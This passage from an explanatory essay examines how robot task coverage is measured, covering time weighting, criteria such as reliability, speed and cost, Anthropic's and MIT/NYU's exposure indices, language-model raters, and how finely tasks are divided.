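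The assumption can also understate a robot's usefulness. Bouquet and Sheffi use the example of farm labour contractors, who hire and supervise crews. They estimate that supervising takes 24% of the job, and directing workers and driving them to the fields takes 5.9%. If each journey took four times as long as each of the other tasks, the 5.9% would rise to 20%, and so would the coverage of a driverless bus that could do nothing else. The method overstates the coverage of robots that do short, frequent actions and understates that of robots that do long, occasional ones.

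Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by supposing that non-routine tasks, which call for judgement or adaptation, take longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new shares when they doubled the length of non-routine tasks, and 56% when they made those tasks five times as long. They conclude that frequency provides most of the information, because yearly counts range from 1 to 2,080 while durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten.

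That seems too optimistic for physical work. The nurse's two tasks differ by a factor of 180, and the test gives the same multiplier to every non-routine task, so it can't detect differences among them. The frequencies also depend on the conversion. Bouquet and Sheffi replaced the 260-day working year with a 365-day one, which also raised the counts for monthly and weekly tasks. The ranking of tasks barely changed, but coverage also depends on the size of the shares, and the original shares explained only 67% of the variation in the new ones.

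They suggest calibrating the durations with time-use surveys. The American survey could supply durations for unpaid versions of tasks, such as cleaning a bathroom, but not for paid work. Timing a sample of workers in the largest occupations would probably help more. Because work is concentrated in relatively few tasks, timing a few hundred of them would correct most of the total weight.

### Does the formula make a sound measure?

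A sound measure of coverage should rise only when the robot's ability rises. The formula meets this requirement as long as the list and the weights stay fixed. If the robot's ability at one task improves and nothing else changes, coverage goes up by that task's share of the weight times the improvement. (Equal weights have a further weakness, because splitting a task the robot can do into several raises the score.)

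A successful robot would change the weights. Suppose the invented household lets its robot do the laundry, the washing-up and the rubbish. A year later, the people in the house spend 40 minutes cooking and three minutes lifting, and their diaries record no other housework. Coverage calculated from the new diaries is zero, because the robot does neither of the remaining tasks. Freezing the weights in a base year prevents this, as when statisticians track prices with a fixed basket of goods. The frozen weights gradually become outdated, so someone has to update them occasionally and publish coverage under both the old and new weights for the year of the change.

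A measure based on usage has a similar problem. Tomlinson and colleagues scored occupations from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They credited an O\*NET activity only if it made up at least 0.05% of usage, then multiplied its weight by the rate at which Copilot completed the task and by the share of conversations in which Copilot could help with a good part of the activity. This is close to the coverage formula, with the product of these three terms as the ability. But scores rose over the nine months of data mainly because people used Copilot for more varied tasks, not because it got better. The scores also depend strongly on the 0.05% threshold, so Tomlinson and colleagues advise comparing occupations with one another and not reading much into the absolute figures.

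The denominator must also be stated, because the formula does not determine which tasks to include. Dropping cooking from the household's list raises coverage by time from 34% to 88%. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) states its denominators. It estimates that current robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks, mostly in limited settings, and that these tasks make up 34% of all working hours. According to a Korean news report by 최 (2026), *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, the study weighted tasks by time and employment and found that physical work takes 46% of working hours, of which robots can do 74%. Multiplying the two gives the 34%.

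Either figure is accurate. Including unpaid work gives a smaller one, because unpaid work takes up about half of the time people spend on tasks they could hand over to someone else. The same robots would cover about 15% of paid and unpaid work together, plus whatever they can do at home. Anthropic counts what robots of all kinds can do, from driverless cars to warehouse machines, so none of these figures describes a single general robot. A claim about one system needs an ability score for that system alone.

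Even a clearly stated denominator may be missing tasks. TaskNet, a Stanford project, collected 2,726 reports from 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no equivalent in O\*NET, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database*. In reports from other workers, O\*NET's list covered 79% of the tasks and TaskNet's covered 89%. The added tasks raised some estimates of AI exposure and lowered others. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, notes that such estimates do not predict how many jobs will disappear. At least some of the six are office occupations, and the lists for manual jobs may be more complete or less complete than these. If interviewers added 20 tasks to a list of 100 and a robot could do half of the old tasks and none of the new ones, its equally weighted coverage would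 fall from 50% to 42%.

The last requirement is a range of uncertainty, which the formula does not provide. If the household had tested its robot 50 times on each of the three chores, chance variation in the trials would put the 29% result between about 27% and 31%. If the time spent cooking could be from 30 to 50 minutes, the result would range from 25% to 34%. In this example, uncertainty about the weights matters more than uncertainty about the robot's performance, although publicity about robots usually focuses on the trials.

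Bouquet and Sheffi calculate standard errors for O\*NET weights. O\*NET publishes the error for each frequency category but not how the errors are correlated, so they choose the pattern that fits the published figures while assuming as little extra correlation as possible. The supervising task for farm labour contractors has a weight of 24% with a standard error of 5.4 points, giving a 95% range of roughly 13% to 35%. That range reflects only sampling error, not error from the equal-duration assumption, which may be the larger problem.

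*Estimating the task content of work* (Bouquet, Bagnoli and Sheffi, 2026) uses a similar method to estimate ranges for whole activities in American warehouse logistics. It estimates that the 15% of activities most exposed to AI account for about 370,000 full-time equivalents, or 17% of the workforce.

Ranges matter most for tracking progress. Anthropic estimates that each year robots have become able to do roughly 2% of the physical work that was still beyond them. With 26% of physical work still out of reach, that would be about half a percentage point a year, too small a change to detect by comparing two separate estimates that are each uncertain by several points. Using the same frozen weights in both years would help, because much of the error in the weights would cancel out.

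## What counts as being able to do a task

The ability scores in the coverage formula depend on what the tester accepts as success. A robot may fold towels all day in a laundry that its maker has rearranged, or fold four once in a stranger's bedroom while an engineer stands by. An ability criterion determines which of these counts as being able to fold towels. Its six main conditions are independence from human control, the kind of place, reliability, speed, transfer and cost.

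### The six conditions

Independence means finishing the task without human help. People can help by operating the robot remotely, or by preparing or finishing the work themselves. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes a cooking robot called Zippy that works on ingredients a person has already peeled and cut, and a robot at Berkeley that positions the planks of a shelf while a person does all the screwing. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, though the company says remote operators had to handle many of the unusual cases.

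One workable measure is how many minutes of human attention a task still needs. If laundry takes a household ten minutes a day without a robot, and four minutes with one to load it and check the pile, the robot saves six minutes and would score 0.6. With a remote operator, the household saves all ten minutes, but a company employee has to spend some of that time instead. For a claim about autonomy, the employee's minutes should count too.

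Place refers to how far people have arranged the surroundings to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks goods from storage pods, works in a zone without people. A home changes every day, and Rivière and Denain point out that nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying new pans or a different duvet.

Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed under a stated definition of success. The reliability a task requires depends on how often the task comes up and how serious a failure is. A robot that does ten chores a day fails about once a day at 90% reliability, once every ten days at 99% and once every hundred days at 99.9%. Rivière and Denain think that more than 90% reliability on laundry folding and cleaning would create a large consumer market, even at a price of about $20,000. For warehouse picking, they put the threshold above 99%.

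Whether a robot seems to have a skill can depend on the success rate required. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the man who set a series of hard everyday challenges says he expected some of them, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, to need a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robots did them within months using only cameras, after people had demonstrated the tasks hundreds of times by remote control. Rivière and Denain put the average success rate across the company's attempts at about 52%. The robots passed if one success is enough, but if they must succeed nine times in ten, an average of 52% means they failed at least two in five of the challenges.

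Speed is the time the robot takes compared with a competent person. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long. This matters less than it seems, because a robot can work longer hours. A robot that works 20 hours a day matches a person's eight-hour shift if it takes two and a half times as long per item. At ten times as long, it does a quarter of a shift. In a home, a slow robot can work while everyone is out. But onions burn if the robot is too slow, and someone who needs help getting to the toilet can't wait long, so a sensible time limit varies from task to task.

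Transfer means doing the task when the object, the kind of object or the place was not in training. An entry such as "unlock a door" refers to any ordinary door. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key in one lockbox and one door. It angled the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests to Rivière and Denain that it had trained on those particular locks.

A tester can check whether a skill transfers to new scenes. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. Artificial Analysis then scores it on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

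Changes in an object's state may be harder to handle than new rooms. Rivière and Denain give the examples of a dishwasher that is nearly full instead of nearly empty and food that has dried onto a plate.

Cost here means the expense of having a robot do a given amount of work, compared with that of paying a person to do it. One recent estimate, described in 中村 (2026), *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, included purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. For the home, Rivière and Denain use the price of a professional cleaner, which averages $175 a visit in the United States. A $20,000 robot that replaced weekly visits would pay for itself in a little over two years. At $130,000, their price for Figure 03, it would take about 14 years. Both payback times assume that the robot does everything the cleaner did.

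A robot has to meet all the conditions at once, so tightening any one of them can only lower coverage or leave it unchanged. Combined coverage can't be calculated from the coverage under each condition alone. Suppose robots are reliable enough on 50% of a list and cheap enough on 40%. Coverage under both conditions could be anything from zero to 40%, depending on how much the two sets of tasks overlap. Multiplying the two to get 20% assumes that reliability and cost are unrelated.

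### How the kind of place changes Anthropic's figure

Anthropic's study of what robots can do, by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, shows how much a single condition can matter. It is an exposure index, which scores how strongly an occupation's tasks relate to what a technology can do, and it covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 O\*NET tasks.

Claude assigned each physical task to one of four levels according to the kind of place in which robots can do it. These include places built for robots, such as a factory assembly line; orderly workplaces, such as a warehouse where people also work; and unstructured places, such as a public road. The table shows how much work falls at each level.

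| Where robots can do the task | Share of all US working time | Share of physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere yet | 12% | 26% |
| Only in places built for robots | 23% | 50% |
| In orderly human workplaces as well | 10% | 22% |
| In unstructured settings as well | 1% | 2% |
| All physical work | 46% | 100% |

The published figure of 74% adds the three levels at which a robot can do the task somewhere, which total 34 of the 46 points. For the same robots in the same year, the total falls to 11 points, or about 24% of physical work, if a task counts only when robots can do it in a workplace laid out for people. If robots must also cope with unstructured settings, the total falls to 1 point, or about 2%. Because the published shares are whole numbers, that last figure could be anywhere from 1% to 3%.

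Which figure to quote depends on the question. An employer can often rebuild a workplace, so an economist asking how many jobs might eventually change has reason to use 74%. But some of the ability in a place built for robots comes from the engineers who set the lighting, the shelving and the position of every part. Some work, such as repairing a leaking roof or caring for a bedridden patient, cannot move to such a place. General robotic autonomy by definition happens in ordinary places, so 24% is the more relevant figure for paid work. Homes are probably closer to the bottom row of the table, and much of that row may be driving, which a household robot does not do.

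Averaging the levels would avoid the choice, but the resulting coverage figure would have no clear meaning. The study's index runs from 0 to 3, and with the shares above, the average physical task scores exactly 1. Dividing by 3 would give "33% coverage", which treats the step from impossible to possible on an assembly line as equal to the step from a warehouse to a street.

The same choice affects the study's broadest result, Anthropic's estimate that about 80% of job tasks, weighted by working time, are exposed to robots or language models. Without the tasks that robots can do only in places built for them, the total would be about 57%, assuming that language models cannot do those tasks either. The ranking of jobs is probably less sensitive to this choice. Driving and warehouse jobs score high, while nursing and general repair score low because robots can do little of that work even in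 tightly controlled settings.

### Tasks that robots can do more cheaply than people

Far fewer tasks count if robots must also be cost-competitive. Anthropic estimates that they are for 0.3% of job tasks, weighted by working time, which is less than a hundredth of the 34% they can do somewhere. Packing is one of the few occupations where robots are cost-competitive. According to 최, they can do 97% of packers' work, so an employer who buys the machine has little work left to pay a person for.

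A robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts into position, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joint. Anthropic estimates that automating the surrounding work as well would cost about five times as much as the human labour. Any task-by-task measure has the weakness that a robot may deserve full credit for a task yet save the employer nothing, because a person is still needed on site for the rest of the job.

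The study also projects that if robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%, by which time prices would be about 70% lower than now. Cutting today's prices by 20% would raise the share only from 0.3% to 0.8%, which suggests that few tasks are close to becoming cost-competitive. 中村 notes that the calculation holds wages and the content of jobs fixed, and that Anthropic also ran scenarios in which progress speeds up.

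Progress has sped up on some measures. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that on one set of real-robot tests, the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and uses $115 of computing, which is more than six hours' pay for a worker on $18 an hour. Playground calculates that if the pace since September 2026 holds for another year, the model will finish about nine in ten of these tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter, at about 40% of today's cost.

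Three months is a short period from which to project a year. Even the optimistic price of $12 equals 40 minutes of that worker's pay for a three-minute job, and it excludes the cost of the robot. But the $12 is for computing, which Anthropic's 3% trend in robot prices does not cover, so the 40-year projection could be too slow if the main obstacle is models rather than machines.

### An index that ranks occupations

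*How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and New York University, builds an index from robot capabilities and worker abilities instead of tasks. The index could easily be mistaken for a coverage figure. The researchers used a language model to extract categories from 78 documents about robotics and condense them into 16 capabilities, such as grasping, walking over terrain and planning a path. For worker abilities, they used O\*NET, which rates each occupation on 52 abilities, such as manual dexterity, depth perception and written expression. A second language model then scored how closely each capability relates to each ability, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related), and the researchers divided the scores by 4.

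Adding up an ability's 16 scores gives its total relatedness, R, which can run from 0 to 16. An occupation's raw exposure is then a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

E = (R₁v₁ + R₂v₂ + … + R₅₂v₅₂) ÷ (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₅₂)

Each weight v is the ability's importance in the occupation (O\*NET's rating divided by 5) times the level the occupation requires (O\*NET's rating divided by 7). Manual dexterity has an R of 7.00 and stamina 2.08. A hypothetical job that needed only these two abilities, with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, would have a raw exposure of 5.8. The last step standardizes raw exposure across all 774 occupations, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average.

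The formula has the same shape as the one for coverage, but R does not measure what a robot can do. Sartor and colleagues told the model to assume that the robot has the capability, and to disregard cost, reliability and whether present-day robots perform at a human level. This sets aside most of the ability criterion. No term in the formula depends on any robot's performance, so the scores would be the same whatever robots could do.

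R mostly counts how many of the 16 robot capabilities involve an ability. Stamina scores low because few of them involve it, although a machine plugged into the mains doesn't get tired. A raw exposure of 5.8 out of 16 therefore doesn't mean that robots can do 36% of the job. The final step removes any remaining information about the absolute level of exposure, because doubling every R, or adding 2 to each, would leave every occupation's final score unchanged.

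The resulting index ranks occupations, with pile-driver operators first, sewing machine operators second and foreign-language lecturers last. Sartor and colleagues call the index an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. That is reasonable as a warning against reading it as a forecast, but a score in standard deviations cannot set an upper limit on a share of tasks. They also find that 18% of workers are in industries with high robotics exposure, where "high" means more than half a standard deviation above the average industry. The 18% depends on that cut-off, and it would not change if every robot became twice as capable.

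The MIT and NYU index's ranking agrees fairly well with Anthropic's, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across the 774 occupations (1 would mean the same order). But dentists and optometrists score high on the MIT and NYU index because their work demands steady hands and good vision, and near zero on Anthropic's because no robot has been shown doing that work. Bank tellers and casino cashiers come out higher on Anthropic's.

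Much of the agreement may come from O\*NET's separation of physical from mental work, which determines most of the ranking. Sartor and colleagues built a cruder index that gives 1 to every physical ability and 0 to all the others, using no information about robots, and its rank correlation with the full version was 0.93. The index is useful for deciding which occupations to examine first, but somebody still has to find out what robots can do in them.

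### Language models as raters

Both studies relied on language models for their ratings, since few teams could pay experts to judge 19,000 tasks. In October 2026, Harry Lyu and Neil Thompson, one of the three researchers behind the MIT and NYU index, published *Right order, wrong scale*, an audit of such ratings. They found that language models can put items in much the same order as people do while getting the overall level of the scores wrong.

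Sartor and colleagues found the same thing when they checked their own scores. They asked seven people to rate 50 of the 832 pairings of a capability with an ability, without seeing the model's answers. The people's ratings and the model's had a rank correlation of 0.81, but the people scored higher than the model in 82% of the pairings. They scored lower on the seven pairings that the model rated highest, by about half a point out of 4. Seven raters are too few to settle how large the error is.

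The researchers also repeated the scoring with a different language model, whose ratings were about 17% higher on average. When they combined the ratings into scores for whole occupations, the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.98. An error that raises or lowers every score equally doesn't change a ranking, so this index can still work with a badly calibrated rater.

Rating errors can distort a coverage figure. If Claude placed one task in five a level too high at each of the three upper levels in Anthropic's study, correcting the errors would lower the 74% to 64% and the 24% to 20%, but would hardly change the order of the occupations if the errors were spread evenly. Nobody knows whether errors of that size exist, or whether they make the ratings too high or too low. 中村 notes that Claude also helped to estimate working times and costs, and that Anthropic sometimes inferred ability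 from examples of similar tasks. Those estimates may share the same errors, and if they do, checking one against another would not reveal them.

A written description also leaves out a lot of what makes a physical task hard. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared how Claude models behaved in six everyday situations when these were described in text and when the models controlled a simulated robot. The models behaved well in nearly all the text versions and much worse with the robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. The experiment tested conduct, so it is only indirect evidence about rating, but a model that misjudges a room when acting in it may also misjudge how hard it is for others to act there.

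Human experts could make these judgments instead. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes studies in which experts judged AI and robots on 13 tasks from six occupations. Such tasks are hard for experts to judge because they often involve physical work in unstructured places and are unfamiliar to many computer scientists. The studies also covered only 13 tasks, far fewer than 19,000.

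It seems best to have a language model rate the whole list, and then have people who know the robots check a sample against recorded trials, starting with the tasks that have the largest weights. In Bouquet and Sheffi's estimates, about 85 tasks account for 18% of American labour, so a modest number of checks would cover a good part of the total. The error rate found at each level could then be used to correct the published shares.

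### Fourteen tasks, one at a time

Rivière and Denain used a slower method in February 2026. They chose 14 tasks, defined success for each, and reviewed the demonstrations and deployments they could find. For each task, they judged the reliability, speed, cost and transfer of whichever robot did it best, whatever its shape, and then assigned the task to one of five stages.

| Stage | What robots have done | Tasks at this stage, February 2026 |
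|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out rubbish |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the skills, fairly reliably, in controlled places | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
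| Pilot deployment | Real work within a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work that meets safety and quality standards | Picking warehouse items; inspecting underwater sites |

Here too, the total depends on the standard for counting a task as done. Two of the 14 tasks (14%) have reached production, four (29%) have reached at least a pilot, and seven (50%) have at least worked in a laboratory. These percentages don't measure coverage, because Rivière and Denain picked the tasks for their economic interest and the evidence available. No single robot does all the tasks in a row.

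Warehouse picking is at the top of the scale because the shelves and lighting stay the same and the job is to move one item from one container to another. Vulcan handles anything from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't manage an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in such warehouses is above 99%.

Robots can do much of a task, such as folding laundry, without meeting the whole definition. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% met the quality standard, but the items were uniform. Physical Intelligence's robots, which fold a wider range, succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans. One of the company's models folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. No company had yet sold a robot that folds the full range of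 clothes an ordinary family owns.

To meet the definition for furniture, a robot must build a model it has not trained on, taking at most four times as long as an average person. The Berkeley robot came closest, but it handled one type of plank and needed special handles on the last plank to grip it.

Transfer had the least evidence of any condition. Most of the demonstrations showed a robot trained on one task in one setting, and Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume transfer unless somebody has shown it. Laundry and tidying were the only household exceptions. A lack of transfer may not matter in a warehouse, where the owner can arrange the building around the machine, but it rules out most uses in homes and on building sites.

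The review is ten months old and partly out of date. Figure's trial of Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes came seven months after it. Playground tracks the share of tasks across five robot benchmarks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose language models that control robots by writing code now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every model built specially for robots. These are benchmark results at a fairly low standard of reliability, so they don't show that any of the 14 tasks has moved into commercial use.

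### Housework

In 1983 *Time* quoted a Wall Street analyst who said a true market for home robots was a decade away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected these and many other forecasts and found that they had so far proved too optimistic.

For the best-known systematic forecast of housework automation, published in 2023, Ekaterina Hertog, Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan about each of 17 housework and care tasks. On average, the experts expected that automation could take over 39% of the time spent on these tasks within ten years, with 59% for grocery shopping and 21% for physical childcare. The forecast runs until 2033, so it is too early to judge its accuracy. It also predates the robot foundation models that produced most of the results described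 here.

The stages in the Epoch AI review allow a rough estimate of how much housework robots can do now. Americans spend 119 minutes a day on household activities, of which 10 go on laundry and 20 on cleaning indoors, including tidying. Folding and tidying have worked in the laboratory, and crediting robots with all laundry and indoor cleaning on that basis gives 30 minutes, or 25%. This is generous, because laundry also includes ironing and indoor cleaning also includes scrubbing the bath. If the bar is a pilot in real homes, the figure from the same six household tasks is zero. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers would raise both figures, but the American diary has no separate times for vacuuming or mowing.

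Failure rates for housework raise the same problem. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. Five months later, Figure's robot failed 44% of the time at three chores in strangers' homes. The difference between the two rates does not measure progress, because the tasks and the conditions for success were different.

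## How finely tasks are divided

A coverage figure also depends on how finely the list divides work into tasks. In O\*NET, hotel housekeepers move linen on wheeled carts. A robot that learned to push the cart could be credited with one of O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities (0.05% of them) or with handling and moving objects, one of its 41 generalised activities (2.4%), which is a share about fifty times as large.

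People can divide work into tasks in many ways. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), who divided all of O\*NET into smaller pieces in *Where can AI be used?*, don't claim that their division is the only correct one. The right size for a task also depends on who is doing the work. Sakib, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers*, quote O\*NET's description of a task as typically the "smallest unit of activity with a meaningful outcome". They think tasks of that size are detailed enough for people but may be too coarse for robots. One example is "Install top wall flashing on a roof edge", which means fitting a strip that keeps water out of a joint. For a robot, they divide this into three smaller tasks, and divide the first, cutting the flashing, into measuring it, marking the line, positioning the saw and cutting.

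How finely to divide tasks depends, in their view, on what the robot can already do. A list written to suit robots would therefore change whenever robots improved. This is a reason to keep measuring robots against a list of human-sized tasks, even if engineers need a finer one.

### Splitting one task into several

The robot in the invented household can do three of five tasks, which is 60% by count. If washing-up is split into clearing the table, washing, drying and putting away, the list has eight entries and the robot can do six. Its coverage by count rises to 75%, although its abilities have not changed. Coverage by time stays at 34%, because the four new entries together take the same ten minutes as the original one.

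Weighting tasks by time doesn't settle how much credit a robot should get for doing part of a task. Suppose the 40 minutes of cooking consist of finding the ingredients (5), chopping (10), stirring the pan (15), and seasoning and serving (10), and the robot can only chop and stir. If cooking is a single task that the robot must finish, the robot gets no credit for it. If each step counts separately, the robot gets credit for 25 minutes, and coverage by time rises from 34% to 72%.

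A finer list can also lower the score. A tester might credit the robot with all 40 minutes of cooking because it can do most of them, and report 95%. Splitting the task would lower the score to 72%. Whether the score rises or falls depends on how the tester counts tasks the robot can only partly do, so a coverage report needs to state that rule.

The order of the steps also matters. Chopping and stirring come one after the other, so the cook can leave the kitchen for 25 minutes. If the robot could find the ingredients and stir but not chop, the cook would have to come back in between to chop. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that AI at work similarly does steps in unbroken runs, and is more likely to do a step if it also does a neighbouring one. People use AI less in jobs where the steps suited to it are scattered.

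Two jobs with the same share of steps covered can offer very different savings. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, the gain from improving AI at one step depends on how well it does the others, and may come only once AI is good enough to make automating a longer run of steps worthwhile. The paper covers AI in general, but the effect is probably at least as strong for robots, because a hot pan is harder to pass between person and machine than a document.

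### Long chains fail more often than their steps

Suppose a task has ten steps and a robot succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If the failures are independent and the robot can't retry a failed step, it finishes the whole task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With a pass mark of 90%, a tester would report complete coverage if they scored each step separately, but none if they scored the task as a whole. To finish the whole task 95% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

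A robot doing a real task can do better or worse than this. If it notices a failed step and tries once more, with the same chance of success, it gets each step right 99.75% of the time and finishes the task 97.5% of the time. Some failures, such as a dropped plate, allow no second attempt. A robot tested on a single step also tends to start from a tidy setup, while in a real kitchen it starts from whatever the previous step left behind, such as unevenly chopped onions, which are harder to fry well. Step-by-step tests may therefore overstate what the robot can finish, and a tester has to run the whole task at least some of the time to find out.

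### Averages and weak links

Economists have studied the same problem in production. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed the "O-ring" model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's summary that if any one step fails, the whole process fails. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), apply the idea to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. Output depends on the qualities of the tasks multiplied together, so automating one task changes the value of automating the others. The worker also has more time for the remaining tasks. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, exposure indices that add up tasks overstate how many workers machines will displace. They would look at the bottlenecks instead of the average.

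One formula covers the range from a plain average to a strict bottleneck:

M = (s₁v₁^ρ + s₂v₂^ρ + … + sₙvₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each s is a step's share of the job, and the shares add up to 1. Each v measures how well or how fast the step goes. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how much a good result on one step can make up for a bad one on another. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) applies a version of this formula to a whole economy, and notes that bottlenecks appear when ρ is below zero and worsen as it falls. Jones and Tonetti call the same condition "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

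Suppose a job has two halves, each of which takes a person an hour. A robot does the first half ten times as fast and the second half at the same speed as the person.

| Value of ρ | How the halves combine | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain average | 5.5 times |
| Close to 0 | Multiplied together (geometric mean) | 3.2 times |
| −1 | One after the other | 1.8 times |
| Very large and negative | Only the slower half counts | The same |

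In the third row, the robot takes 6 minutes for one half and then 60 for the other, or 66 minutes instead of 120. The last row describes an assembly line, where both halves run at once and finished goods come off at the pace of the slower one. The plain average would be right only if extra output from the fast half could replace missing output from the slow half.

Averaging suits tasks whose results are useful separately. The coverage formula can reasonably average across a list of chores, because emptying the bins helps a household even if nobody has done the laundry. The weak-link view suits the steps within a chore when the robot works alone, because a half-cooked meal can't be eaten. If a person is there to do the remaining steps, the average over steps is a fair estimate of the time saved, apart from the time lost in handing over.

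General robotic autonomy means working without human help, so it seems best to require the robot to finish each task and to average scores only across tasks. A task then ends when its result becomes useful on its own, which is close to O\*NET's "meaningful outcome". This narrows the choice of where to divide tasks but doesn't settle it, because usefulness depends on the setting. Chopped onions are a useful result in a restaurant that pays someone to chop them, but a family at home needs a finished dinner.

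### Cutting O\*NET finer

Three recent studies have divided O\*NET's entries further. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) divide them the least, in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, a working paper from George Washington University. They noticed that many task statements combine thinking with manual work. In "Diagnose and repair heating systems", for example, finding the fault takes mostly judgement, while the repair follows a known procedure but requires working by hand in an awkward place. A single score for the whole task would have to average the two parts.

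They split such tasks using O\*NET's own links between tasks and detailed work activities, which turned 18,796 tasks into 23,850 task-and-activity pairs. Three language models then rated each pair from 0 to 4 for how much reasoning it requires, how hard it is physically and how far rules restrict the use of AI. When the models disagreed, each one saw the reasoning of all three and rated the pair again, and the majority rating stood. Weighted by working time, 49% of work is purely digital. Another 15% requires only sensing or moving around, and 36% requires handling objects. In a little over half of that last group, the surroundings are unpredictable. (Anthropic's estimate that physical tasks make up 46% of working hours falls between the 36% and the 51% that includes sensing and moving around.)

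Anyone can check how this method splits tasks, because O\*NET publishes the links. But it can't divide tasks more finely than those links do. The 18,796 tasks gained only 5,054 extra entries, so at least 73% of them were not split. The resulting activities aren't always clearly separate either. One of a chiropractor's tasks, diagnosing health problems, becomes three activities: gathering information from the patient's history, examining the patient and diagnosing the condition. The models rated examining and diagnosing as equally hard physically, although a chiropractor could in principle make a diagnosis from notes and scans. O\*NET's frequency ratings are also for whole tasks, so dividing a task's time among its activities requires an assumption.

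Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also discuss weak links, where speeding up one task does little for a worker's output because a different task limits it. They think this effect is probably small in practice, because jobs tend to bundle tasks with similar demands. Their heating example seems to contradict this, at least for skilled trades.

In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) divide work much more finely to see what a single exposure score for an occupation leaves out. Their example is a plumber called to a burst pipe, whose work includes taking the call, noting the address, choosing tools, travelling, reassuring the customer, finding the leak, cutting out the damaged section, fitting a new one, testing it, collecting payment and filing the record. Software that took the call, noted the address, collected payment and filed the record would get credit for four of these 11 steps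 without fixing the pipe.

Gao and Huang used language models to break O\*NET's detailed work activities into "micro-actions" like these. Four models each drafted a sequence of steps for an activity, read one another's drafts and voted on the best version. Three stronger models settled the contested cases, and the researchers dropped 126 activities on which the models could not agree. This left 1,961 activities and 15,817 micro-actions, about eight per activity. They grouped the micro-actions by similarity of wording, then compared the groups using an index from 0 to 1 of how far AI could take over an activity.

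Two groups stood out. Physical work with tools averaged 0.05 and planning and design averaged 0.50, while the averages of the other six groups were all within about 0.11 of one another. In 20,000 random regroupings of the same activities, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was never as large. Earlier research had mostly treated exposure as a smooth scale. Even so, most work is in the broad middle, and the group averages are no more concentrated at two ends than chance would produce. Gao and Huang themselves reject the idea that work falls into two clusters.

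To check their grouping, they divided the seven main classes of micro-action into 12, which split the class for diagnostic work into three. Of these three, monitoring equipment averaged 0.03 and analysing data averaged 0.60, a wider gap than between the highest and lowest of the original seven classes. The broader class had combined them because words such as "inspect" and "examine" appear in both. A middling score may therefore mean that a category mixes very easy and very hard work.

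The study has several limits as a basis for scoring robots:

- Gao and Huang asked the models for five to twelve steps per activity, so the average of eight, and with it the total of 15,817, largely reflects that instruction.
- The steps are scripts that language models wrote, and nobody watched a worker carry them out. Gao and Huang acknowledge that constant vigilance and unspoken adjustments are underrepresented, and these are much of what makes physical work hard for robots.
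- The micro-actions have no durations, so a count of them can't give a share of working time.
- The index scores whole activities. The individual micro-actions have no exposure scores of their own.

Three people who did not know the study's hypotheses gave 79 of the breakdowns a completeness score of 4.98 out of 5. They also found that some went beyond the activity or included filler steps.

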